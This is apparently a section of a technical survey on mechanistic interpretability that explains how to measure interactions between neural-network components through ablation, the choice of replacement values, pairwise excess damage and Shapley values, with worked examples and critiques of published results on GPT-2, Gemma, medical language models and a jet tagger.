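When the replacement is zero and both components are at half strength, each single damage falls from 6 to 3, but the mixed difference falls from 6 to 1.5. Partial suppression can therefore make interactions look small relative to single effects. A backup head that becomes active only after most of another head's output is removed might show no interaction.

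### Drawing replacements together or separately

When resampling two components, the experimenter can take both replacement outputs from the same prompt or from different prompts. This choice makes no difference when only one component is ablated, but it can change the value with both ablated, and therefore the mixed difference.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a small example in which a function multiplies two inputs that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The average product is 0.5 if we draw the two inputs together and 0.25 if we draw them independently. When both inputs are 1, the value is 1 if we keep both and 0.5 if we keep one and replace the other with a random draw. The mixed difference is therefore 0.5 with joint draws and 0.25 with independent ones, while the total credit to divide rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

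For any product, joint resampling gives

(a − E[a])(b − E[b]) + Cov(a, b),

while independent resampling gives only the first term, the same as mean ablation. The covariance can reverse the sign. In the earlier example with a = 3 and b = 2, averages of 4 and 1 give −1 with independent draws, but if the covariance is 2, joint draws give +1.

The result also depends on how the interaction is defined. MacLeod and colleagues use joint draws for the overall average but measure each single effect with the other input averaged separately. For a product, their interaction is (a − E[a])(b − E[b]) − Cov(a, b), which is −3 in the same example.

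Joint draws take the replacements for all ablated components from the same input, so the replacements are consistent with each other. On the Mary-and-John task, all the ablated heads would carry information about the same other sentence, and the network might assign high probability to that sentence's answer. Independent draws take each replacement from a separately chosen input. This keeps correlations between the components from affecting the measured interaction, but it can combine information from sentences that contradict each other. Independent draws are usually easier to interpret for measuring whether two components interact in the network's computation.

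*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists random, conditional and interventional baselines as the common choices for replacing input features. Conditional sampling draws the missing values to fit the remaining ones, which avoids impossible combinations. But Sundararajan and Najmi found that it can give credit to features the model never uses, as it did in a diabetes model where seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction. Conditional sampling works even less well inside a network. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so a replacement that fitted them would restore the original value.

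### Fitting constants to pairs and larger sets

The best constant for a component depends on what else is ablated. Suppose the loss is the squared error in the product of the two inputs that are always equal. The best replacement for either input alone is 1, which does no damage because the other input determines the answer. Using 1 for both inputs makes the product always 1 and the average loss 0.5. Choosing the two constants jointly makes the product 0.5 and the average loss 0.25. The damage is super-additive either way, but by twice as much when the constants are chosen separately.

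If the experimenter refits the constants for each coalition, v(S) becomes the best performance the remaining components can achieve. The replacement values then differ between the terms of a mixed difference, so part of the interaction may come from the refitting. Refitting also takes a lot of compute, because n components have 2ⁿ coalitions, and Li and Janson describe fitting constants for every candidate circuit as intractable. Using one fixed set of constants avoids both problems but allows more spoofing in coalitions where those constants fit poorly.

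### How much the choice matters in trained networks

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the Mary-and-John task and measured the damage by KL divergence. The last column below gives the median, across components, of the ratio of damage under optimal ablation to damage under that row's method.

| Ablation | Average damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this damage |
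|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

Optimal ablation was bound to do less damage than zero, mean and resample ablation, so only the size of the gap is informative. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage measured with those three methods for a typical component is spoofing. Researchers studying interactions often decide which components to pair based on the damage from ablating each one alone. The rankings from zero and counterfactual ablation have a correlation of 0.590, so the two methods would often lead researchers to choose different pairs.

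The choice of replacement also affects judgements about whole circuits. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside a circuit with fitted constants, the damage was only 29% lower for the best circuit they found than for a hand-identified circuit of the same size. With the other replacements they tested, the damage was 84–85% lower for circuits that were smaller than the hand-identified one. The hand-identified circuit therefore looks close to the best for its size only with fitted constants.

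The choice of replacement can even change whether a head appears to help or hurt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* corrupted the repeated name in the Mary-and-John prompts, either by adding random noise to its representation or by swapping in the other name, and then restored one head at a time. A first-layer head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt performance with the noise but not with the swap.

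The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. On intact prompts, the name-mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After the swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, which was now the correct one. After noise, their attention was split, with 0.26 going to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name-movers recovered the full logit difference after the swap, but only about half of it after noise. The paper recommends swapping words where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence.

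*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* compared inserting activations from another input into a circuit with zeroing that circuit. On a scale where 1 is full recovery of the behaviour, the two effects differed by between 0.224 and 0.852 across the five test cases. The paper treats insertion and zeroing as different operations, which is better than regarding one as a faulty estimate of the other.

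Broader conclusions often stay the same when the replacement changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads that mattered most for mathematical word problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced attention patterns in 180 small transformers with either uniform attention or the average pattern, and both replacements changed the models' behaviour in the same direction.

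In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation on five models and six tasks. Ablating the heads and MLPs important for one task damaged other tasks about as much as that one, whereas ablating the neurons important for a task mainly damaged that task. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. In *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, preliminary tests on reasoning models found that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, so the study relied on zero ablation.

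These comparisons all measure the damage from ablating one component or one set. Interactions are likely to be more sensitive to the choice of replacement, because it can change every value in the mixed difference except v(N). If each of the other three values changes by up to 4 points, the mixed difference can change by up to 12.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* tested how replacement values affect interaction scores, though on small tabular tasks. Its method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, records each input's gain, meaning how much the input reduces the model's loss, in different contexts. An input's redundancy score is its gain when it is the only input present minus its smallest gain in any context, and its synergy score is its largest gain minus its gain alone. Switching from uniform random replacement values to values resampled from the data changed redundancy scores by 0.098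 on average and synergy scores by 0.105, with median relative changes of 9.8% and 5.4%. On the task with eight continuous inputs, the average changes were larger, at 0.184 and 0.190.

The paper reports that the rankings remained stable, which is encouraging for comparisons between inputs. But it used only mean ablation for its GPT-2 heads, so the test does not measure how much interactions between heads depend on the replacement.

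### What to report

A study of interactions should state what replaced each component, why the experimenters chose it, and whether the signs and rankings of the interactions hold with a different replacement. In a similar protocol from *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, experimenters choose a background that suits the domain, justify it, compare several plausible ones, and document how much the results change.

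To interpret a mean ablation, readers need to know which prompts supplied the average, and at which positions and what point in the layer the experimenters overwrote the output. For resampling, they also need to know whether the experimenters drew the components' replacement values jointly, and for fitted constants, whether they refitted them for each coalition. It is also worth checking that every component received the same treatment. MacLeod and colleagues note that in the original experiment on name-movers and their backups, the experimenters resampled the name-movers but knocked out the backups.

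The second replacement should differ from the first in a way that matters for the research question. Comparing mean ablation with zero ablation tests whether the interaction depends on the component's average output, whereas comparing means from two samples of the same prompts tests only for sampling error. If the interaction changes sign between replacements, the study should report both values, since their average could be near zero and suggest that the components do not interact.

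## Measuring pairs by ablating each component and then both

The most direct way to find interactions is to ablate each component alone, then every pair, and compare the damage. This gives a matrix with one entry for each pair.

### The procedure

The experimenter first fixes the prompts, the outcome and the replacement values, and then takes four steps:

1. Run the intact network and record v(N) on each prompt.
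2. Ablate each component i alone and calculate its damage D(i) on each prompt.
3. Ablate each pair i and j together and calculate D(i,j).
4. Subtract to get the excess damage, D(i,j) − D(i) − D(j), and average it over the prompts.

The excess damage is minus the mixed difference with everything else working, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

If head i feeds head j, ablating i alone also changes j's output, and D(i) includes the effect of that change. When both are ablated, j's output is fixed at its replacement value, so i can no longer affect the result through j. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs, so any interaction between them must arise later in the network or in the formula for the outcome.

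### The number of runs

A matrix for n components takes 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 runs, which is 10,441 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each run covers the whole set of prompts, so 100 prompts require about a million passes through the network, which is manageable for a small model. A model with 1,024 heads would need 524,801 runs. GPT-2 small also has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. An ablation doesn't affect earlier layers, so a run can start from saved activations at the first ablated layer.

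Most researchers reduce the number of runs further by testing fewer pairs. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that recognises jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, that come from top quarks. They ranked its 16 attention heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, then tested all 15 pairs among the top six. This takes 32 runs, compared with 137 for testing every pair. But this selection method misses perfect backups, such as heads A and B in the three-head network, because ablating either one alone does no damage.

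The network's weights offer another way to choose which components to ablate together. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated the match between the directions each head writes to and the directions later heads read from, then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. One community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Because the method doesn't use the damage from ablating each head alone, it can pick out heads that seem useless on their own.

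### Noise and controls

Every ablation uses the same prompts, so the experimenter can calculate the excess damage for each prompt and take the standard error of those values. Bootstrapping also works, as long as each resampled prompt keeps all four of its measurements. Treating the four averages as independent would usually overstate the error, because a prompt that is hard for the intact network tends to be hard for the ablated ones too. Errors are also shared across the matrix, because a chance overestimate of D(i) makes every entry in row i too low.

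Even if no pair interacted, about 237 of the 10,296 pairs would exceed a threshold of two standard deviations in one direction by chance. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, had the same problem when they searched medical language models for important MLP columns (the weights through which single neurons write to the residual stream). In one model, AlphaMed-8B, they tested 505 candidates against such a threshold and kept 64. They calculated that up to 18% of those could be expected to pass by chance. Correcting for multiple tests helps, as does remeasuring the selected pairs on new prompts.

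An excess can be statistically reliable but unremarkable if any two ablations of that size would interact as much. The appropriate control is a set of random pairs from the same layers whose components cause similar damage when ablated alone. Matching the damage matters because larger effects tend to produce larger interactions, as the formula ab·g″(x) suggests, even when the only source of interaction is a curved outcome scale.

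Wang used controls of this kind to assess the damage from ablating whole sets of heads. The prompts consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the outcome was how much better the model predicted the copy than the original. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in GPT-2 small's community with their means removed 94.7% of this gain, while random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating the corresponding community removed 101.3% of the gain, but layer-matched random sets removed a median of 97.1%, so Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

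Five random sets, the number Wang used each time, may be too few. Among the controls for one group of 24 heads in GPT-2 small, the median loss was 5.6%, but the loss for one set was 36.1%. To test for an interaction, the experimenter would also need to ablate the two halves of each random set separately and compare excess damage as well as joint damage.

### Why ratios are unstable

Some researchers divide the joint damage by the sum of the single damages. A ratio of 1 means the damages add. For heads A and B in the three-head network, the ratio is 1/0, which is undefined.

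Small damages from single ablations are nearly as troublesome. If ablating each of two heads alone causes damage of 0.01 and ablating both causes 0.03, the ratio of the joint damage to the sum of the single damages is 1.5. An error of 0.01 in the joint damage could move the ratio to 1 or 2. The same error would change the ratio by only 0.005 if each single ablation caused damage of 1.

The sum of the separate effects can also be small because two large effects cancel. In six medical models, Shreyas and colleagues ablated selected attention heads, selected MLP columns and then both. They measured how much each ablation changed the correct answer's lead, in logits, over the strongest wrong answer. In Meditron, ablating the heads increased the lead by 0.234 and ablating the columns reduced it by 0.400, so the expected joint damage was only 0.166. An error of 0.1 in the measured joint damage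 would change the ratio of measured to expected damage by 0.60 in Meditron, but by 0.013 in AlphaMed-8B, where the expected damage was 7.628.

Shreyas and colleagues warn about this. Their largest relative excess, 68% in AFM-OpenMed, comes from dividing 0.122 by 0.180. They base their main observation on the plain difference in AlphaMed-8B, where the joint damage was 1.806 less than the sum. They measured this once, without estimating its variance, and nobody has replicated it. It is safer to report the excess with its standard error. Readers who want a relative measure can divide the excess by v(N), which is the same for every pair.

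### The starting point decides which interactions appear

The matrix above starts from the intact network. An experimenter can also start with every component under study ablated, restore them singly and in pairs, and calculate the mixed difference v(i+j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none). In the three-head network, where C supplies the information and either A or B can deliver it, no pair interacts in both matrices.

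| Pair | Single damages | Joint damage | Excess damage from the intact network | Mixed difference from the fully ablated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B and C | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

When we start from the intact network, only A and B interact, and they are substitutes. When we start from the fully ablated network, only the pairs that include C interact, and they are complements. The first matrix shows that A and B back each other up but not that both depend on C, while the second shows the dependence but not the backup. Both are correct, but the first is more useful for predicting what happens when components fail, and the second for finding small sets of components that can do the task.

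Interactions among three or more components can be missing entirely from one of the two matrices. Suppose any one of three heads is enough for the task. Ablating two of them from the intact network does no damage because the third remains, so every entry in that matrix is zero. If the task needs all three heads, the matrix measured from the fully ablated network is all zeros instead, because restoring only two heads recovers no performance. This second problem may be common in language models, where a task often needs more than two heads.

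In a few measurements, Rai and Ganguly started with all 16 heads of the jet tagger ablated and restored the top six one at a time. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Restoring head 3 of layer 1 (L1H3) fifth raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, a larger gain than from any of the three heads restored just before it. They conclude that L1H3 works properly only when the earlier heads do. This is plausible, but they tested only one order, so L1H3 might have added as much if restored second.

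### Which sign means redundancy

Researchers who measure joint damage use different names for the result. The table gives examples from four studies. Its figures are KL divergences for Gemma, percentages of the gain from repetition for GPT-2, and logits for the other models.

| Ablated components | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Excess damage | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
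| Jet tagger: L0H1 and L0H2 (Rai and Ganguly) | 2.244 | 0.732 | −1.512 | redundant |
| AlphaMed-8B: heads and MLP columns (Shreyas and colleagues) | 7.628 | 5.822 | −1.806 | redundant |
| Gemma-2-9B-it: L22H10 and L22H11 (Jain and colleagues) | 0.019 | 0.004 | −0.015 | strongly redundant |
| Gemma-2-9B-it: L22H9 and L22H3 (Jain and colleagues) | 0.018 | 0.032 | +0.014 | synergistic |
| GPT-2 small: L4H11 and 24 other heads (Wang) | 15.4 | 72.9 | +57.5 | redundant |

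Three of the studies treat sub-additive damage as redundancy, while Wang uses "redundancy" for super-additive damage. Wang's usage fits backups, because ablating a component together with its backup causes super-additive damage.

Rai and Ganguly justify their reading by saying that when they ablate one head, the other partly compensates. But compensation pushes the result the other way. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit difference, and when one is missing the other makes up a share c of the loss. Each single damage is then 1 − c. The joint damage is still 2, because neither head is left to compensate, so the excess is

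2 − 2(1 − c) = 2c,

which is never negative. Jain and colleagues make a similar argument about a group of six heads, which they think compensate for each other when all six are ablated. Heads that are all ablated can't compensate for one another.

The redundancy reading makes sense if two components' contributions overlap and ablating either component loses the shared part. Suppose components i and j have separate parts uᵢ and uⱼ and share a part s. In a chain, where both links are necessary, ablating either component loses s. The single damages are then uᵢ + s and uⱼ + s, the joint damage is uᵢ + uⱼ + s, and the excess is −s. If the components are instead spare copies, s is lost only when both are ablated. The single damages are then uᵢ and uⱼ, the joint damage is still uᵢ + uⱼ + s, and the excess is +s.

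The confusion may come from applying a rule about adding parts to measurements that remove them. When two sources provide the same information, the second adds little to the first, so their gains are sub-additive, while the damage from removing them is super-additive.

| Structure | Gain from restoring each alone | Gain from restoring both | Damage from ablating each alone | Damage from ablating both |
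|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perfect backups | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Two links in a chain | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Similar outputs don't show whether or how two heads interact either. Rai and Ganguly point out that the average outputs of L0H1 and L0H2 are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 would mean the same direction). Two heads that write in the same direction could contribute separately (zero excess damage), saturate a later stage that needs only one of them (positive excess damage), or both be necessary to push that stage past a threshold (negative excess damage).

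The result for AlphaMed-8B looks more like dependence than redundancy. Ablating the MLP columns lowered the outcome by 2.071 logits when the heads were intact, but by only 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265 once the heads were ablated. The columns may process information that the heads supply. A floor on the outcome probably doesn't explain this pattern, because another experiment in the paper implies that the correct answer's average lead in this model was about 27.6 logits, far more than the 5.822 lost when both were ablated.

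### When ablating two heads does less damage than ablating one

The jet-tagger pair is stranger than an ordinary chain. The damages from ablating L0H1 and L0H2 separately sum to 2.244, so at least one of them is 1.122 or more, but ablating both heads together does only 0.732. Ablating the second head must therefore improve the result if the more damaging head is already ablated.

The published sums for the 15 pairs are enough to work out the damage from ablating each component alone. Ablating L0H1 does 1.512 and ablating L0H2 does 0.732. Taken at face value, the measurements imply that L0H2's output lowers the logit difference by 0.780 when L0H1 is missing. This would be a case of opposing effects, where L0H2's output is useful only in combination with L0H1 and misleading without it.

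Another experiment by Rai and Ganguly gives this some support. They ran the network on a corrupted jet and inserted one head's output from the original jet. L0H1 scored +4.25 and L0H2 scored −1.92, on a scale where 1 means that the insertion restores the original logit difference. The opposite signs are consistent with it, but the scale divides by a difference of only −0.068, so a small change in that difference could change the scores a lot.

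There is a less interesting explanation. The joint damage for L0H1 and L0H2 equals the damage from L0H2 alone to three decimal places, and the same is true of all four pairs of heads that share a layer, within rounding.

| Pair | Larger single damage | Smaller single damage | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.512 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.498 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.498 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
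| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

Opposing effects could produce this table only if the more important head of each pair contributed exactly nothing whenever the other was ablated. A programming error would produce it more easily. If the code went through the heads from most to least important, and the setting for the second head in a layer overwrote the setting for the first, only the less important head would be ablated. We can't tell from the published numbers which explanation is right, but anyone repeating the experiment could find out by checking whether both heads' outputs are zero during the joint run.

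Comparing heads with similar outputs doesn't help to decide, because they form the same four pairs. The other 11 pairs, which span two layers, have much smaller effects. The four that include L0H1 have excess damages between −0.31 and −0.44, as we might expect if L0H1 supplies information to the later heads. The remaining seven lie between −0.18 and +0.02. Rai and Ganguly give no error bars for the pairs and no comparison with random pairs, so it is hard to know whether the smaller values differ from zero.

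Other studies also contain cases where more ablation does less damage. In Gemma-2-9B-it, ablating L22H11 alone produces a KL divergence of 0.011 when the model is playing a warm, agreeable character, but ablating L22H10 as well reduces this to 0.004. Changes that partly cancel in the logits would explain this drop better than the account given by Jain and colleagues, who describe the two heads as backups for each other. With good backups, ablating either head alone would do little and ablating both would do more. In Pythia-160m, Wang found that ablating most of a community removed 92.1% of the gain from repetition, and that ablating its three induction heads as well lowered this figure to 86.2%.

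### Groups of heads

The same subtraction works for groups, but the result combines the interactions of many pairs and larger combinations into one number. Jain and colleagues ablated the top six and then the top ten heads while the model played each of three sycophantic characters. The ratio of the heads' joint damage to the sum of their individual damages was between 0.17 and 0.24 for six heads and between 0.96 and 1.48 for ten.

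For the warm character, going from six heads to ten raised the summed damage from 0.032 to 0.072, but the joint damage rose twelvefold, from 0.0057 to 0.0696. The ratio of joint to summed damage for ten heads was 0.963, which Jain and colleagues call approximately additive. Since six of those heads fall far short of additivity, interactions of opposite sign are probably cancelling in the total, rather than the ten heads contributing separately. Because the outcome is KL divergence, even purely additive changes to the logits could give n heads any ratio from 0 to n.

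Wang's measurements on GPT-2 small show such a cancellation, because they split the community of 30 heads into parts.

| Ablated heads | Share of the gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| L4H11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

The five induction heads and the remaining 25 have an excess of 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 percentage points, which Wang describes as overlap between the parts. Most of it is unavoidable, because the two separate damages sum to 133.7% and a network can't normally lose much more than 100% of its gain. The rest would fit a chain in which the induction heads depend on L4H11, which attends to the previous token and has the strongest connection of any head to the inputs that the induction heads use to find an earlier occurrence of the current token.

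Within the group of 25, the excess has the opposite sign. Ablating L4H11 destroys 1.9% of the gain when the other 24 heads are working, but a further 59.4% when they are already ablated, an excess of +57.5 points. Some of the 24 can probably supply the same information about previous tokens as L4H11. The two excesses add up to +18.5 points, which equals the damage from ablating all 30 heads minus the summed damage from ablating each of the three parts separately.

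The balance between the two effects differs from model to model. In GPT-2-medium, ablating the five induction heads destroys only 4.7% of the gain and ablating the rest of the community destroys 75.4%, but ablating both destroys 93.4%. The excess is therefore +13.3 points, compared with −39.0 points for the same split in GPT-2 small.

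## Computing Shapley values for neurons, heads and layers

A matrix of pairs measures interactions from one starting point, either the intact network or the fully ablated one. Shapley values take into account every combination of the other components being intact or ablated, but they score components individually. To calculate them, we ablate every component under study, then switch the components back on one by one and record how much each changes the outcome. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

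### The formula and a worked example

For component i in a set of n components,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S+i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In the three-head network, C supplies the information and either A or B can deliver it. There are six orders.

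| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The formula gives the same values without listing the orders. Head A adds something only when C is working and B is not, so the only coalition that contributes to its value is S = {C}, with a weight of 1!·1!/3! = 1/6.

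### Comparison with single ablation

Single ablation scores A, B and C at 0, 0 and 1. C gets all the credit because single ablation tests each head only with the other two working, as if that head were always the last to switch on. A gets its Shapley value from the order C, A, B, in which it switches on after C but before its backup, B. B likewise gets its value from the order C, B, A.

A component comes last in one of every n orders, so its Shapley value is D(i)/n plus the contribution from the other orders. From this, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) conclude in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that single-ablation scores, which they call leave-one-out values, cannot be Shapley values unless the component adds nothing to any smaller coalition.

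That conclusion is too strong. The proof relies on the other orders contributing something other than zero, but they could contribute exactly enough to make the scores equal. If three heads each add 1 whatever the others do, every head has a single damage of 1 and a Shapley value of 1. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) notes that if the errors from compressing a model's layers were additive, the Shapley value would reduce to the isolated effect. The two scores always agree in an additive network, so a gap between them proves that some components interact.

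Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's practical advice survives the correction, because two perfect backups get equal and positive Shapley values instead of zeros.

### What the four axioms mean for a network

Much of the popularity of Shapley values comes from a uniqueness theorem. Rozemberczki and colleagues state that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity in every game. These axioms describe a fair way to divide a reward among people. Network components don't receive rewards, so applying the axioms to them needs a different justification.

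Efficiency requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(none), the gap in performance between the intact network and one with every component under study ablated. This total depends on the replacement values and on the state of the remaining components. For the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, it was either 4.75 or 2.24. A claim that a head has 20% of the credit is therefore incomplete without the total.

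Efficiency allows Shapley values to be reported as percentages of the total damage. When two components are perfect backups for each other, the damages from removing each one alone add up to 0% of the total. When they are two links in a chain, those damages add up to 200%. Shapley values add up to 100% in both cases.

The drawback is that components share the credit for a job that any of them could do. Suppose C needs at least one of m interchangeable heads to deliver its information. Then C has a Shapley value of m/(m+1), and each of the m heads has 1/(m(m+1)). With one such head, C and the head get 1/2 each. With ten, C gets 10/11 and each head gets 1/110, although every head still does what it did before. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for a model's input features.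 Counting an exact copy of one feature as an extra player changes the scores of the other features too, even if the predictions stay the same.

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, raise a different objection to the efficiency axiom, which requires the players' Shapley values to sum to the value of the full group. Game theorists usually assume that players join the full group because they benefit from cooperating, so it makes sense to divide the group's value among them. But a trained network uses all its parts whether or not they work well together.

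The symmetry axiom gives equal scores to two components that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them, even if they perform different functions. In a two-head chain, for example, the head that finds a name and the head that copies it to the output get equal scores, because neither contributes anything without the other.

The null-player axiom gives a score of zero to a component that never changes the outcome, whichever other components are working. A dormant backup is not a null player, because it changes the outcome once the primary component is removed. The converse is false, because a component can score zero when its effects cancel.

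Linearity requires that when an outcome is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores for those two. Kumar and colleagues doubt that importance should have this property. They cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and null player. Without it, other rules are possible, such as dividing the total equally among all components that have any effect.

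Ghorbani and Zou point out that performance on a test set combines performance on single examples, so it makes sense to combine neurons' Shapley values in the same way. For example, several hospitals could each compute the values for a model's neurons on private patient data and then pool them. Pooling works for outcomes that are averages over prompts, such as accuracy or the mean logit difference, but not for a ratio of two averages.

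### How joint effects enter the scores

With two components, the Shapley value is what a component adds on its own plus half the mixed difference:

φᵢ = v(i) − v(none) + ½[v(i+j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)].

Both components receive the same half, so their scores can be identical in networks that work very differently.

| Structure | Neither works | Only i | Only j | Both | Single damages | Shapley values | Mixed difference |
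|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect backups | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | +1 |
| Separate contributions | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

The first three rows have the same Shapley values. In the last row, each component raises the outcome by 1 when the other is ablated and lowers it by 1 when the other is intact. These effects average to a Shapley value of zero, the same as for a component that does nothing.

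Chang and colleagues extend the formula to any number of components, n. A component's Shapley value is what it adds on its own plus a weighted sum of its mixed differences with other components. The sum covers every other component j and every set T of the remaining components that could be working, with weight |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n!. In the three-head network, head A adds nothing on its own. Its mixed difference with C is 1 when B is ablated, with a weight of 1/3, and its mixed difference with B is −1 when C is working, with a weight of 1/6. Its other mixed differences are zero, so its Shapley value is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. This small score combines a positive term from A's dependence on C with a negative term from its overlap with B.

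Dividing each group's joint effect, or Harsanyi dividend, equally among its members gives the same result. A and C have a joint effect of 1, and so do B and C. The joint effect of all three is −1, because the full network achieves 1 rather than the 2 obtained by adding the pairs' effects. Head A gets half of the effect it shares with C and a third of the three-way effect, or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Head C gets half of each pair's effect and a third of the three-way effect, or 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

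Because of equal division, whether component i ranks above component j does not depend on what the two achieve together. The difference between their Shapley values, φᵢ − φⱼ, is a weighted average of v(S+i) − v(S+j) over coalitions S that contain neither component, so it includes no value measured with both working.

### Disputes over what the scores mean

Since negative mixed differences lower the Shapley value, components that can replace each other score less. Chang and colleagues consider this a form of undervaluation. In one of their examples, the outcome is

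max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where each x is 1 if that player takes part and 0 otherwise. Player 8 achieves 7 alone and player 4 achieves only 4. But player 8 has a Shapley value of 2.5 and player 4 has 3.25, because players 5, 6 and 7 are almost as good as player 8. Chang and colleagues propose keeping the positive mixed differences and dropping the negative ones, which gives player 8 a score of 7 and player 4 a score of 4.

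The Shapley ranking is more useful for deciding which parts to protect from failure, because removing player 4 from the full group lowers the group's value by 3, while removing player 8 lowers it by only 1. The proposed scores are better for finding every part that can do a job, but they don't add up to the total, since two perfect backups would each score 1 when the total is 1.

Kumar and colleagues question whether people can learn anything they want to know from an average over so many comparisons. They discuss beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have at least one of two mutations. This example has the same structure as the three-head network, with temperature in place of C. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer necessary causes when they explain an event, so they would name the temperature. Splitting the credit among the temperature and the two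 mutations goes against this preference.

Single ablation fits Lipton's view exactly, since it gives temperature a score of 1 and each mutation 0. The Shapley values still rank temperature first, and they also show that the mutations matter. The objection is more serious for anyone predicting the result of an experiment, because ablating head A does damage of either 0 or 1, depending on which other heads are working, and never its Shapley value of 1/6.

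Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs whose averages are zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. The two multiplied components with outputs of 3 and 2 also had equal Shapley values when the replacement value was zero. Equal values are reasonable for ablation, because replacing either component's output with zero makes the product zero. They would be misleading as a guide to small changes, because adding 1 to the smaller output raises the product by 3, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by only 2.

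Two papers on input features apply a stricter test, in which a feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

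The closest equivalent of relevance for a network component is belonging to a minimal working set, such as A and C. If the outcome is all-or-nothing and restoring a component never makes it worse, a component has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to such a set. Real networks contain components that make the outcome worse in some contexts, so a Shapley value near zero doesn't establish that a component is irrelevant.

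### Neurons, heads and experts

The best evidence for Shapley values as rankings comes from ablating the components they rank highest. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, using each filter's mean output as its replacement value and overall accuracy as the outcome. Ablating the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference, but this is a weak control when most filters have scores close to zero. They also scored filters in a face-recognition network that made biased predictions about black women. Zeroing the few filters most responsible for the bias reduced the disparity without much loss of overall accuracy.

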